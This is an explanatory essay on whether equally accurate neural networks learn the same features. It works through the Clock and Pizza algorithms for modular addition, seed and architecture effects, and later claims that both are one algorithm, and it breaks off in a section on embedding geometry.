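# When Equally Accurate Neural Networks Compute Differently: Evidence Against Universal Features?

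## The universality hypothesis and the argument from divergent solutions

The universality hypothesis is the claim that artificial neural networks trained on similar tasks develop similar features and circuits. Roughly, they represent the same properties of their inputs and combine them in the same ways. The claim matters most in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to work out how a network arrives at its answers from its internal numbers. Researchers have tested it on image classifiers, small networks that do arithmetic, language models, and recurrent networks, which take in a sequence one step at a time. In several of these cases, two networks with the same score appeared to compute the answer differently. Whether this counts against the hypothesis, and against the idea that a network's features correspond to real divisions in the world, depends on what differs between the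 two networks and how much an equal score guarantees about them.

### Inside a network

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Its basic unit, the neuron, multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results and passes the total through a simple non-linear function. A common choice is the ReLU (rectified linear unit), which leaves a positive total unchanged and turns a negative one into zero. The output is called the neuron's activation. Neurons are arranged in layers, and each layer feeds the next. Without the non-linear function, a stack of layers could compute only what a single linear layer can.

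Neural networks handle only numbers, so they first convert each word or symbol into a learned list of numbers called an embedding. In a transformer, the architecture at the core of current chatbots, attention then moves information between positions in a sequence. For each position, an attention head mixes the contents of the positions it can draw on, in proportions it assigns, and adds the mixture to that position. Finally, the network produces a raw score, called a logit, for every possible answer, and its answer is the one with the highest logit. A network that adds hours on a twelve-hour clock has twelve logits.

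Training sets a neural network's weights. It starts with random values, measures the network's error on examples (the loss), and adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, repeating this many thousands of times. The loss surface is the loss pictured as height in a landscape with a horizontal direction for each weight, and training moves downhill on it. The seed is the number that fixes the random choices in training, such as the starting weights and the order of the examples.

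The loss landscape has many low points, and in large networks a great many of them may be equally low. Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, relays computer scientist Mikhail Belkin's suggestion that in networks with more weights than they need, every local low point is also a global one. If so, a low loss is not enough to identify one solution. When training runs from many different starting points end in the same type of solution, that type is an attractor, and a task may have several. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, searched nine seeds of Pythia-14M, a small open language model, for attention heads that attend to the immediately preceding word or word fragment. The heads tended to form in either the third or the fourth layer, and Trott suggested that the weights might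 have more than one attractor here.

A feature is a property of the input that a network represents internally, usually as a direction, which is a weighted combination of neurons in one layer or, in the simplest case, a single neuron. Freiesleben's two conditions for saying that part of a network represents a concept are that the part becomes active when the concept is present and that removing or altering it changes what the network does with the concept. A circuit is the set of neurons and weights that together carry out one part of the computation. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) traced a circuit in the image classifier InceptionV1 whose weights make a car-detecting neuron respond to windows at the top of its field of view and wheels at the bottom. An algorithm is the procedure that turns input into output, described without reference to the neurons that carry it out.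 "Look for windows above wheels" is part of an algorithm, and quite different neurons could carry it out.

### From convergent learning to a periodic table

By 2015 researchers knew that image classifiers trained from different random starting weights often reach about the same accuracy. In *Convergent Learning*, Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) asked whether such classifiers also learn the same features. They trained four copies of a variant of the classifier AlexNet on ImageNet photographs, changing only the random initial weights. The four networks each classified between 58.65% and 58.84% of the validation images correctly. For each neuron in one network, the team then searched the same layer of another for the neuron whose activations across those images correlated best with its own.

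In the first layer, the best-matched pairs of neurons had correlations near 1 and the worst about 0.3, so some features recurred across networks while others seemed specific to one. Mutual information, which also captures non-linear relations, gave nearly the same pairs, and seven of the eight best matches in the first layer were unchanged. But Li and colleagues recognized a problem with matching neurons one to one. If one network uses six neurons for human faces and another uses five, the sixth gets an almost unrelated partner even though both networks represent the same information. They concluded that groups of neurons in different networks often span the same small subspaces (sets of directions) without sharing the individual directions.

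Olah and colleagues gave the idea its current name and made it the third of three "speculative claims" about neural networks: "Analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks." Their examples came from vision. Curve detectors respond to a curved edge at a particular orientation, and high-low frequency detectors respond to fine detail on one side of a patch and coarse detail on the other. Both appeared in four quite different architectures (AlexNet, InceptionV1, VGG19 and a residual network), and some low-level features also formed in models trained on a different set of photographs. They called this evidence anecdotal. They also explained that correlations like those from 2015 would not settle the matter, because detectors for fur texture and for dog bodies would fire on many of the same pictures and still be importantly different features. A proper test would identify the same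 feature in many models, and then show that the same pattern of weights connects it to its neighbours in each.

They hoped for a "periodic table of visual features", a catalogue that researchers could fill in once and use for many models. If universality were mostly false, they wrote, interpretability researchers would have to concentrate on a handful of socially important models "and hope they stop changing every year". They compared this to a biology in which every species had cells with a completely different set of organelles and proteins, so that studying cells in general might make little sense. They did not think this outcome would end the study of circuits, and they allowed for intermediate cases, in which only some lessons carry over from one model to another.

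Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, distinguish two forms of the hypothesis. Strong universality is the claim that all similarly trained networks learn the same features and circuits. Weak universality is the claim that the networks share underlying principles, but that the features and circuits that implement them in any one network are partly arbitrary. The strong form matters more in practice, because if it holds, a detailed account of one small network's features and circuits is informative about the large networks that people use. If it fails, the principles may transfer but the detailed account does not, and Chughtai and colleagues thought effort should then shift toward automated tools that can examine each important model directly. A later survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) by Barez, Wu and colleagues, defines the terms slightly differently,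 with weak universality as convergence on shared algorithms and strong universality as convergence on shared internal representations. Two networks that share some principle but use different algorithms therefore fit the 2023 definition of weak universality but not the 2026 one.

### Natural kinds and the argument from divergence

The comparison with the periodic table relates to the philosophical idea of a natural kind, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Kinds* (2008) defines as a grouping that reflects the structure of the natural world rather than human interests and actions. The chemical elements are the standard example. Knowing a thing's natural kind helps predict its behavior, so someone who learns how one sample of gold behaves can expect the same of other samples. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Kinds* gives "footwear under $100" as a contrasting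 example, a grouping based on a buyer's budget. Things that appear to be one kind can also turn out to be two, as with jade, a name for two different minerals.

Universality resembles independent discovery, so it can look like stronger evidence for natural kinds than it is. When networks with different random starts and architectures all develop curve detectors, one explanation is that curves are there in the visual world to be found. Culcu (2025), in *Bridging Philosophy and Machine Learning*, writes that if networks discover real patterns, their representations should converge across architectures. The reverse inference, from convergence to real patterns, is much weaker because convergence has other possible causes. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared language models on a standard measure of representational similarity and obtained 0.864 for untrained models with random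 weights, against 0.612 for trained ones. Shared architecture alone can evidently produce considerable similarity. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) makes the more general point that convergence is compatible with the modest claim that models trained on large datasets develop similar useful structures, whatever the structure of reality.

The argument from divergence needs only the stronger direction, and runs it in reverse:

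1. If the task or the world fixed which features a network learns, then equally good networks for the same task would share their features.
2. Some equally good networks do not share their features.
3. Therefore neither the task nor the world fixes, in that way, which features a network learns.

The argument is valid, so a critic has to reject a premise or show that the conclusion is weaker than it looks. The further claim that learned features are not natural kinds also depends on the assumption that a natural kind would be fixed in this way, and philosophers disagree about what natural kinds require.

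Premise 1 comes from a realist picture that Bosch, Sommers and colleagues (2026) describe and oppose in *The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis*. On that picture, there is one best way to represent the world and capable systems approach it, so features that only one system has are errors or leftovers of incomplete learning. They call this the "Anna Karenina scenario", after Tolstoy's line that all happy families are alike. A realist can use it to discount the 2015 result, since those classifiers got about four images in ten wrong and the features unique to each network may be part of what they got wrong. This reply is less convincing for small networks that learn an exact arithmetical rule and make practically no errors, which is one reason toy tasks matter so much in this debate.

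Bosch and colleagues favor the view that there can be several equally valid optima. On this view, systems share structure where their data, goals and physical limits overlap, and differ where these differ. This explains well enough why a bee and a bat perceive the world differently. It explains less about two networks that have the same architecture, data and objective and differ only in their seed, because every constraint the account appeals to is the same for both. Chance is the likelier explanation for those pairs. The task may narrow the possibilities to a few good solutions, while the seed determines which one a given network reaches. If so, premise 1 is too strict, and the argument refutes strong universality for the task in question but not weak universality.

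### What can be the same, and what an equal score leaves open

Two networks can be alike in one respect and different in another, so Premise 2 is less straightforward than it looks. These respects are easy to separate in sorting programs. Insertion sort takes the items of a list one at a time and puts each in its place among those already sorted. Merge sort cuts the list in half, sorts each half by the same method, and then merges the halves by repeatedly comparing their front items. The two programs have the same input-output behaviour on every list of numbers, but they follow different algorithms. On a thousand numbers in reverse order, insertion sort makes 499,500 comparisons and merge sort makes fewer than 9,000. Two copies of merge sort, one in Python and one in C, with different variable names and different places in memory, share both behaviour and algorithm and differ only in implementation.

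A network's implementation is its particular arrangement of neurons and weights. Much of the variety among implementations is trivial. Li and colleagues pointed out that reordering the neurons of a layer, and rearranging their outgoing weights to match, leaves the network computing exactly the same function. The first layer of their classifiers has 96 channels (groups of neurons that apply one filter across the image), which allows about 10<sup>150</sup> orderings. Trott notes that the position of an attention head within its layer is just as arbitrary, so finding an operation in head 3 of one network and head 7 of another is no evidence that they use different methods. Across the Pythia models, Trott found that heads attending to the previous item emerged at nearly the same stage of training in every seed, around a thousand steps in, while their location varied much more.

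The algorithm is the harder level to judge. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, borrow the neuroscientist David Marr's distinction between the goal of a computation, the algorithm that achieves it and the physical implementation. They argue that a faithful explanation of a network must match its intermediate steps as well as its outputs. But whether the steps match depends on how finely they are described. A merge sort that cuts its list into thirds is the same algorithm as the ordinary version when described coarsely ("divide, sort, merge") but a different one when described finely. The same ambiguity applies to Clock and Pizza, two proposed algorithms for modular addition, so anyone who claims that two networks "compute differently" should always state how finely they were compared.

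In both premises, "equally good" usually means scoring equally on a stated test, and networks with equal scores can still behave differently. Two of the 2015 classifiers scored 58.65% and 58.84%, but in principle they could both be right on as few as 17.5% of the images, with only one of them right on each of the others. Even networks that fully succeed at a task can behave differently. *Agent Embeddings* (2018) studies small networks that keep a pole upright on a cart by pushing left or right. It gives the example of the sequence left, right, left, right and its mirror image, which are opposite at every step, though on average both may keep the pole balanced. The successful networks in that study diverged in their actions but had more similar internal representations than the unsuccessful ones, so different behaviour does not imply different features either.

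Two networks that give identical answers on every test example can also differ on other inputs. Freiesleben observes that even the best possible predictor is defined only for inputs that can occur in the data; outside them, any number of functions fit equally well. One failure Freiesleben cites is a classifier that told huskies from wolves by the snow in the background. A second classifier might use the animal's appearance instead. If the test photographs come from the same source as the training data (in-distribution examples), and every wolf in that source stands in snow and no husky does, the two classifiers can get exactly the same score. On photographs from a different source (out-of-distribution examples), they would give different answers for a husky standing in snow.

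## Clock and Pizza: two reported algorithms for modular addition

Modular addition is addition that wraps around at a fixed number, the modulus. On a twelve-hour clock, a three-hour meeting that starts at 10 ends at 1, so 10 + 3 = 1 modulo 12. In general the inputs a and b are whole numbers from 0 to p − 1, where p is the modulus, and the answer is the remainder after dividing a + b by p. (On the clock, 12 stands in for 0.)

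Modular addition suits the argument from divergence because it has finitely many inputs. With a modulus of 59, there are 59 × 59 = 3,481 ordered pairs. Two networks that answer all of them correctly have no untested input left on which to disagree, so any difference between them is in how they compute the answers.

### Numbers on a circle

A network starts training with no information about the order of the numbers. Each number, such as 7 or 8, is a separate symbol with its own embedding. After training, the embeddings often lie on a circle. The number a sits at the angle wa, so on a circle of radius 1 its coordinates are (cos(wa), sin(wa)). The angle w between one number and the next is 360° × k/p, where the whole number k is the circle's frequency.

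Modulo 12, frequency 1 places consecutive numbers 30° apart, as on an ordinary clock face. Frequency 5 places them 150° apart, so the order around the rim is 0, 5, 10, 3, 8, 1, 6, 11, 4, 9, 2, 7. Both arrangements handle the wrap-around, because twelve steps of either size lead back to the start. A trained network typically has several circles with different frequencies, each in its own pair of directions.

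### Clock: adding the angles

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, took apart a one-layer transformer that adds modulo 113. They were studying grokking, in which a network first memorizes its training examples and only much later, and quite suddenly, starts to get new ones right. The algorithm they found, which later papers call Clock, has three steps:

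1. Place a and b on the circle, at the angles wa and wb.
2. Find the point at the angle w(a + b), using the identities cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb) and sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb).
3. Score each candidate answer c by multiplying the coordinates of this point by those of c and adding the two products (a dot product). The result simplifies to the logit cos(w(a + b − c)).

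With modulus 12 and frequency 1, the correct answer scores 1 for every a and b, and the numbers on either side of it score 0.87.

Step 2 is the difficult one because it multiplies a quantity that depends on a by one that depends on b. ReLU neurons can only approximate a product. Attention can multiply more directly because it scales the content it moves by the proportion it assigns, and both can depend on the inputs. In the network Nanda and colleagues studied, the proportion a head gave to a was approximately one half plus a small wave in a minus the same wave in b. The content also carried waves in a and b, so the mixture contained products of waves in a and waves in b. Two of the four heads did this, each for one frequency, while the other two only made the embeddings larger. The MLP layer, a block of ReLU neurons after attention, completed the calculation.

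Both measurements and interventions support this account. The network used five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52), and waves of the form cos(w(a + b − c)) at those frequencies accounted for 95% of the variance in its logits. Removing any one of the five from the logits raised the loss considerably, while removing everything except these five lowered it by 70%. The team also replaced the activations of 433 of the 512 neurons in the MLP layer with simple formulas in sines and cosines without changing the network's accuracy.

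Several frequencies work better than one because a single wave barely separates the right answer from some of the wrong ones. At frequency 14 modulo 113, an answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998, compared with 1 for the right answer. At frequency 35 the same wrong answer scores −0.990, so its total over the two waves is far below the right answer's.

### Pizza: averaging the points

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, asked what happens when attention cannot do the multiplying. They described an alternative that starts from the same circle and scores the candidates in the same way, but uses the midpoint between the two points instead of the sum of their angles. Averaging the coordinates and applying the standard identities for sums of sines and cosines gives:

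midpoint = cos(w(a − b)/2) × (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2))

The coordinates on the right give a point on the rim, at half the summed angle. The factor in front pulls that point toward the center by an amount that depends on how far apart a and b are. All pairs with the same sum therefore have their midpoints on one straight line through the center, and each sum has its own line. To find the answer, the network must work out which line the midpoint is on. The points nearest to any one line form two opposite slices, which is why the algorithm is called Pizza.

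The midpoint's direction gives half the summed angle. When the factor in front is negative, the midpoint lies on the opposite side of the center, which adds half a turn. Doubling the angle gives the full sum in either case, because the extra half turn becomes a full turn and leaves the direction unchanged.

Exact doubling would bring multiplication back, since cos 2t = cos²t − sin²t. But a difference of two squares factors:

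cos 2t = (|cos t| − |sin t|) × (|cos t| + |sin t|)

The second factor always lies between 1 and about 1.41, so |cos t| − |sin t| is a slightly flattened copy of cos 2t. The two are equal at every multiple of 45° and never differ by more than 0.17. ReLU neurons can produce absolute values easily, because |x| equals ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x).

If the midpoint has coordinates x and y, then |x| − |y| is approximately |cos(w(a − b)/2)| cos(w(a + b)). The same calculation with the axes turned by 45° gives the matching sine. Scoring these two numbers against each candidate c, as in Clock, gives the Pizza logit:

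|cos(w(a − b)/2)| cos(w(a + b − c))

This is the Clock logit multiplied by a factor that depends only on the difference between the inputs. The right answer still gets the highest score, except when the factor is zero, but the size of that score now varies from one pair to another. Three sums modulo 12 show how much:

| Sum modulo 12 | Clock, frequency 1 or 5 | Pizza, frequency 1 | Pizza, frequency 5 |
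|---|---|---|---|
| 6 + 7 = 1 | 1 | 0.97 | 0.26 |
| 10 + 3 = 1 | 1 | 0.26 | 0.97 |
| 1 + 7 = 8 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

On the ordinary clock face, 6 and 7 are neighbors, so their midpoint is almost on the rim. The points for 10 and 3 are 150° apart, so their midpoint is close to the center. This shrinks all the logits for that pair by the same factor, leaving the right answer at 0.26 and its nearest rivals at 0.22, close enough for a little noise to change the result. The situation is reversed at frequency 5, where 10 and 3 are neighbors on the rim. Adding the logits from the two circles gives the right answer 1.22 and no other candidate more than 0.61, so several circles together can handle pairs that one of them handles poorly.

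They cannot do this for 1 + 7, because the two points are exactly opposite each other and their midpoint is the center, which is also the midpoint for 2 + 8 and 3 + 9. Numbers that differ by 6 are opposite at every odd frequency. At even frequencies, 1 and 7 share a point, but the right answer, 8, also shares a point with 2, so the two answers tie. No combination of ordinary Pizza circles therefore gets this sum right. When the modulus is an odd prime, no two points are exactly opposite, because the number of evenly spaced points is odd, but some pairs are still nearly opposite. Modulo 59, the worst pairs on any one circle give the right answer a logit of only 0.027.

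### Two networks with perfect scores

Zhong and colleagues trained one-layer transformers to add modulo 59 on 80% of the 3,481 pairs, and kept the runs that answered the remaining 20% without error. They examined two of the networks closely. In Model A they held the attention constant, so that it always adds the contributions of a and b with equal weight. Model B has ordinary attention. Both developed circular embeddings, and the team concluded that Model A runs Pizza and Model B runs Clock. (The opening of the paper's Section 4 swaps the two names by mistake. The measurements leave no doubt that Model A is the Pizza network.)

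One of Zhong and colleagues' two measures, gradient symmetricity, compares how the two inputs, a and b, affect a logit. The gradient of a logit with respect to an embedding is the direction in which a small change to that embedding raises the logit fastest. Gradient symmetricity is the average cosine similarity between the two inputs' gradients. Cosine similarity is 1 when the gradients point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Pizza uses the two embeddings only through their average, so a small change to either has the same effect and the two gradients are identical. In Clock, each input's gradient depends on the position of the other input. Over 100 random combinations of a, b and c, Model A scored 99.37% and Model B 33.36%.

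Model B's score, a third of the way up the scale, rules out a pure Pizza but is also higher than a pure Clock's would be. An ideal Clock network would score about 0%, because the angle between the two gradients in the Clock formula is w(a − b), and the cosine of that angle averages to zero over all pairs.

Distance irrelevance, the other measure, captures how little the logit of the correct answer depends on the difference a − b. It is the standard deviation of the correct logits among pairs with the same difference, averaged over all differences and divided by the standard deviation over all pairs. A value near 0 means that the difference almost completely determines the correct logit, as in Pizza, and a value near 1 means that it hardly matters. Model A scored 0.17 and Model B scored 0.85. Typical Pizza networks lie between 0 and 0.4 and typical Clock networks between 0.4 and 1. In an ideal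 Clock, the correct logit would be constant and the ratio undefined, so a Clock network's value depends on its imperfections.

A more direct test is to compare the logits with the formulas. Zhong and colleagues reduced Model A's embeddings to one circle at a time and recorded all 59 × 59 × 59 logits. For each of the three main circles, the Pizza formula accounted for about 99% of the variance and the Clock formula for about 75%. Because the two formulas share a factor, the Clock formula would account for roughly 80% of the variance even in a perfect Pizza network, so the 75% is not evidence that Model A is partly a Clock.

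The reduction, called circle isolation, provides perhaps the best evidence. It keeps only the chosen principal components of the embeddings, the directions in which they vary most. With one circle, Model A answered 32.8% of the pairs correctly, and its accuracy fell to zero at particular differences between a and b, as the Pizza formula predicts. With three circles, it answered 91.4% correctly. Model B's accuracy did not depend on the difference, and it reached 100% with three circles. So the two networks give the same answers when intact but make different mistakes when reduced in the same way, which would be hard to explain if they differed only in trivial details such as the order of their neurons.

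Model A also had a partial remedy for near-opposite pairs, a second circle at double the frequency of each main one. Two numbers that are opposite on the main circle coincide on the doubled one, so their average there is on the rim, and the right answer is at the opposite position on the main circle. For 1 + 7 modulo 12, both numbers sit at 60° on the doubled circle, and the opposite angle, 240°, is where 8 sits on the ordinary clock face. The remedy gives the wrong answer for neighboring numbers, but for those the main circle is strong enough to outweigh it. By the end of training Model A hardly needed the extra circles, since removing them lowered its accuracy only to 99.7%. The paper does not explain how this fits with the 91.4% for three circles.

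There is less evidence for how the network doubles the angle. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) points out that the original team confirmed this step by running every input through the MLP layer and inspecting the outputs, which doesn't show how the weights produce them. The team did examine the weights of one related network without attention, where 44 hidden units served the first circle and their weighted sum closely approximated a wave at twice the angle. That circuit was messier than the formula with two absolute values but served the same function.

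Zhong and colleagues also defined Pizza by the extra factor in the logits rather than by the circuit that produces it. They did so because a short proof shows that any linear combination of the sines and cosines of two inputs that treats both inputs alike factors into the cosine of half their difference and a term that depends only on their sum. A network that feeds its neurons the sum of the two embeddings will therefore tend to show the Pizza factor, whatever the neurons do next. This makes "Pizza" a fairly coarse label, since two networks could both fit it and still use different circuits to double the angle.

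### Between the two models

To find out what determines whether a network learns Clock or Pizza, Zhong and colleagues blended the two kinds of attention using a setting called the attention rate, which runs from 0 to 1. At 0 the attention is constant, as in Model A, and at 1 it is ordinary, as in Model B. At 0.3, the network uses 30% of its own attention pattern and 70% of the constant one. They trained many networks at random rates, some with a width (embedding length) of 128 and others with widths from 32 to 512.

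Architecture affected which algorithm the networks tended to learn. Among networks with circular embeddings, Pizza dominated at low attention rates and Clock at high ones, with a fairly sharp transition between them. The transition point rose almost linearly with width, so wider networks needed a higher attention rate for Clock to dominate. The proposed explanation is that widening a network makes its linear layers more capable, whereas each attention proportion remains a single number. This fits the data, but the team did not test it separately.

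Some networks near the boundary had intermediate scores on both measures. Zhong and colleagues suggest that these may be hybrids, with some circles running Clock and others Pizza, but they inferred this from the gradual change in the scores, without examining the inside of such a network. A network that ends as a Clock may also pass through something like Pizza during training. In one network with ordinary attention, a Pizza-like pattern appeared early in training and then gradually faded.

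The diagram leaves out most of the successful networks. Only 34.31% of the one-layer runs with perfect validation scores counted as circular, and for networks with two, three and four layers the figures were 9.95%, 11.55% and 6.08%. The others had embeddings along lines or more complicated curves, and the team left these networks' algorithms for future study. If those networks use neither Clock nor Pizza, solutions to this small task vary much more than the contrast between the two suggests.

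Other studies report more uniform results. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) calls the circular arrangement a "robust empirical regularity" of modular-addition research, and lists *The Clock and the Pizza* among the studies that support it. Nanda and colleagues varied the depth, the modulus and the amount of training data, and found some version of Clock in every network that generalized and had been trained with weight decay (a penalty on large weights), including all five of their two-layer networks.

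Part of the disagreement may come from how the two teams tested for circles. Zhong and colleagues took the four largest principal components of a network's embeddings, measured how much of each a single wave could account for, and required an average of at least 99.5%. A network with one clean circle and a messier second pair of directions would fail this test and still use its circle. Nanda's team instead looked for the frequencies that mattered to the output, which is less strict. So 34.31% is the share of networks with very clean circles. The share that use circles in some way is probably higher, but measuring it would require analyzing the networks that failed the test.

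### How much the seed alone changes

The argument from divergence requires networks that have the same architecture and training and differ only in their seed. Models A and B do not qualify, because their attention differs. Constant attention removes the component that multiplies in Clock and feeds the neurons the sum of the embeddings, which nearly builds in the Pizza factor. The contrast between the two models counts against the ambitious hope that networks with different architectures will share their circuits, but it does not show whether the task determines the solution for a given architecture. The runs behind the phase diagram have a similar limitation, since each had its own randomly drawn attention rate and practically no two differed only in their seed.

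The clearest effect of the seed is on the frequencies. Nanda and colleagues trained five networks with identical settings and different seeds, and all five used Clock, with these frequencies:

| Run | Frequencies used, modulo 113 |
|---|---|
| Main network | 14, 35, 41, 42, 52 |
| Seed 1 | 2, 9, 19, 31 |
| Seed 2 | 40, 44, 53 |
| Seed 3 | 31, 45, 49, 52 |
| Seed 4 | 17, 32, 42, 51 |

No two networks use the same set of frequencies, and the number of frequencies also varies. The position of a on the frequency-14 circle is a feature of the main network but of none of the others. This is enough to make Premise 2 true and to refute the literal form of strong universality for this task. The five networks do share the same method, as weak universality predicts.

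The frequencies vary because the task does not favor any of them. Multiplying every number by 5 modulo 12 turns the correct sum 10 + 3 = 1 into 2 + 3 = 5, which is also correct, and the same relabeling turns a frequency-1 circle into a frequency-5 circle. With a prime modulus, a relabeling of this kind can turn any frequency into any other. Nothing in modular addition therefore favors frequency 14 over 2, and when the settings are identical, only the seed can determine which one a network uses. Under Premise 1, a task fixes the features of every network that solves it, but modular addition cannot fix the frequencies.

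The seed may also be able to switch a network from Clock to Pizza, but this is less certain. *The Clock and the Pizza* lists initialization in its abstract as one of the causes of different algorithms. The most direct evidence in the paper is a single network with ordinary attention and a width of 1,024. After "several tries" at these settings, the team obtained a circular network with a distance irrelevance of 0.156 and a gradient symmetricity of 0.995, well inside the Pizza range. They do not report how many tries it took, or whether the other attempts produced Clock networks or networks without clean circles. The result is some evidence that the seed can have this effect, but it does not show how often.

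Two years later, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) studied a larger sample in *On the geometry and topology of representations*. They trained 703 networks of each of four architectures to add modulo 59, varying only the seed within each architecture, and computed both measures over every combination of inputs and candidate answers. The networks with ordinary attention varied widely on both measures and overlapped substantially with the constant-attention networks. The two groups still differed on average, clearly in gradient symmetricity and more modestly in distance irrelevance. The greatest contrast was between two simpler architectures without attention. Networks that added the two embeddings were at the Pizza end of both scales, and networks that placed them side by side were at the other end.

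Architecture therefore has the larger influence on where a network falls, but the seed can also move it a long way. If Clock and Pizza were two distinct attractors for the ordinary-attention architecture, its networks should cluster around two values, with few in between. A continuous range would fit better with one family of solutions that varies by degree. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues go further and argue that the supposed Clock and Pizza networks run the same algorithm. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues the same.

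## The case that Clock and Pizza are one algorithm

Two 2025 papers reject the contrast between Clock and Pizza, and both have Gavin McCracken and Gabriela Moisescu-Pareja as joint first authors. The earlier one, *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, proposes that every network that learns modular addition uses the same type of neuron and the same general procedure. In the later one, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues study the shapes that groups of these neurons form and reexamine the two networks that Zhong and colleagues published as examples of Clock and Pizza.

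### One type of neuron

The original contrast was about what attention passes on to the ReLU neurons. McCracken and colleagues start with the neurons themselves. Their "simple neuron" has one frequency and two phases, φ₁ and φ₂. Its preactivation (the total before the ReLU) is

cos(wa − φ₁) + cos(wb − φ₂)

and its effect on the logit of a candidate answer c is proportional to cos(wc − φ₁ − φ₂).

For example, in addition modulo 12, a neuron of frequency 1 might have φ₁ at the position of 3 on the clock face and φ₂ at the position of 4. Its preactivation is highest, at 2, for the inputs 3 and 4, and it raises the logit of 7 the most. For 4 + 4, the preactivation is 1.87, and the neuron still raises the logit of 7 slightly more than that of 8, the right answer. But other neurons of the same frequency have other phases, and the errors largely cancel when the network adds their contributions.

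A simple neuron adds a wave in a to a wave in b without multiplying them. In Clock, multiplication starts in the attention layer, so the preactivations of the first ReLU layer should already contain products. If that layer consists of simple neurons, its preactivations don't contain the products that Clock would produce.

To test the model, McCracken and colleagues trained networks with one to four layers over a grid of learning rates and weight decays, using ten seeds at each setting. They then replaced the neurons' preactivations with fitted waves. A setting passed only if all ten networks still answered every test pair correctly, and most settings passed. Sums of simple waves were enough in every layer of the networks without attention (MLPs), but only in the first layer of the transformers. Fitting the later transformer layers also required second-order waves, which depend on the sum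 a + b.

Nanda and colleagues had used second-order waves to describe the neurons of a one-layer transformer. Their description may conflict less than it seems to with the simple-neuron one, because putting a simple neuron's total through a ReLU produces some second-order waves. A description of the neurons' values after the ReLU can therefore contain products even when a description of their values before it contains none.

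### Approximate cosets

The general procedure takes its name from the Chinese Remainder Theorem. When a modulus is a product of factors with no common divisor, the remainders for those factors determine the number. Since 12 = 3 × 4, one can find 10 + 9 modulo 12 by working modulo 3 and modulo 4 separately. The sum leaves remainder 1 when divided by 3, so the answer must be 1, 4, 7 or 10. It leaves remainder 3 when divided by 4, so the answer must also be 3, 7 or 11. The answer is therefore 7, the only number in both lists.

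Each of these sets is a coset, meaning that its numbers share a remainder. A neuron can pick out a coset if its frequency and the modulus have a common divisor greater than 1. For example, at frequency 4 modulo 12, the wave repeats every three numbers, so the neuron responds identically to 1, 4, 7 and 10. No frequency does this when the modulus is prime, and the theorem then does not simplify the computation.

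McCracken and colleagues therefore introduce the approximate coset, a run of numbers that are adjacent on the circle for one frequency. On the frequency-5 circle modulo 12, the neighbors of 7 are 2 and 0, so a neuron that peaks at 7 responds nearly as strongly to those two. On the frequency-1 circle, the neighbors of 7 are 6 and 8, so the runs 2, 7, 0 and 6, 7, 8 share only 7.

The "approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem" procedure takes a few frequencies, finds the run of plausible answers on each frequency's circle, and chooses the answer that lies in all the runs. A network does this by adding logits. Clock and Pizza both fit this description because both build several circles and add up the results.

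### Why a few frequencies are enough

A wrong answer is hard to tell from the right one only if the two are close on every circle the network uses, and each additional circle cuts the chance of that by a roughly constant factor. The number of wrong answers grows in proportion to the modulus n, so the number of circles needed to tell them all from the right answer grows only with the logarithm of n.

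For the exact statement, McCracken and colleagues model the logit of candidate k as the sum of m waves cos(w(k − a − b)), with frequencies chosen at random. The right answer then scores m. With probability at least ρ, it beats every rival by more than δm, provided that

m > (2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1)

For n = 59, a success probability of 0.9 and a margin parameter of 0.1, the right-hand side is 4.65, so five frequencies are enough for the right answer to score 5 and every wrong answer to score less than 4.5. Doubling the modulus raises the right-hand side by only 0.57.

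The derivation is heuristic because it treats the top of each wave as a parabola and uses a rough approximation in its last step. Without that approximation, the same argument gives four frequencies instead of five. The values of ρ and δ are also free choices, and McCracken and colleagues say it isn't clear which ones suit a real network. So the formula supports logarithmic growth much better than it supports any particular number of frequencies.

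A more serious limitation is that the formula gives every circle equal weight for every pair of inputs, as in Clock. In Pizza, a circle contributes little when a and b are nearly opposite on it, so some pairs have fewer useful circles than the formula assumes. In practice, this seems to have little effect on the number of frequencies. The team trained MLPs with moduli from 3 to 4,999 and both types of transformer with moduli up to 4,013, and logarithmic curves fitted that number very well. *Unifying Mechanistic Interpretations of Neural Networks Trained on Modular Addition*, a workshop abstract from the same year by Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, reports nearly identical constants for the two types of transformer.

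Trained networks also do somewhat better than they would by choosing frequencies at random. Across 100,000 random seeds for addition modulo 91, networks that had learned frequency 2 were less likely to have learned 1 or 4. When one frequency is double another, both leave many of the same wrong answers close to the right one, so the second helps less in telling them apart than an unrelated frequency would.

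Networks with one-hot inputs and only one hidden layer do not follow the logarithmic rule. One-hot inputs give each number its own input line, with no learned embedding. These networks learn every available frequency, which is 29 of them modulo 59. Adding either a trainable embedding or a second hidden layer reduces the number to the handful found in earlier studies. McCracken and colleagues say they do not know why. Their formula explains why a few frequencies are enough, but not why some networks use all of them. They define the procedure as using a logarithmic number of frequencies, so these networks are instances of it only if that definition is read more loosely.

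### Discs and tori

The second paper asks what shape the preactivations make when all neurons of one frequency are taken together. Each input pair gives one point, whose coordinates are the preactivations of those neurons. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues prove that for simple neurons the shape depends on how the two phases are related:

- **Equal phases.** If φ₁ = φ₂ in every neuron, two numbers determine all the preactivations: cos wa + cos wb and sin wa + sin wb. These are twice the coordinates of the Pizza midpoint, and over all pairs they fill a disc.
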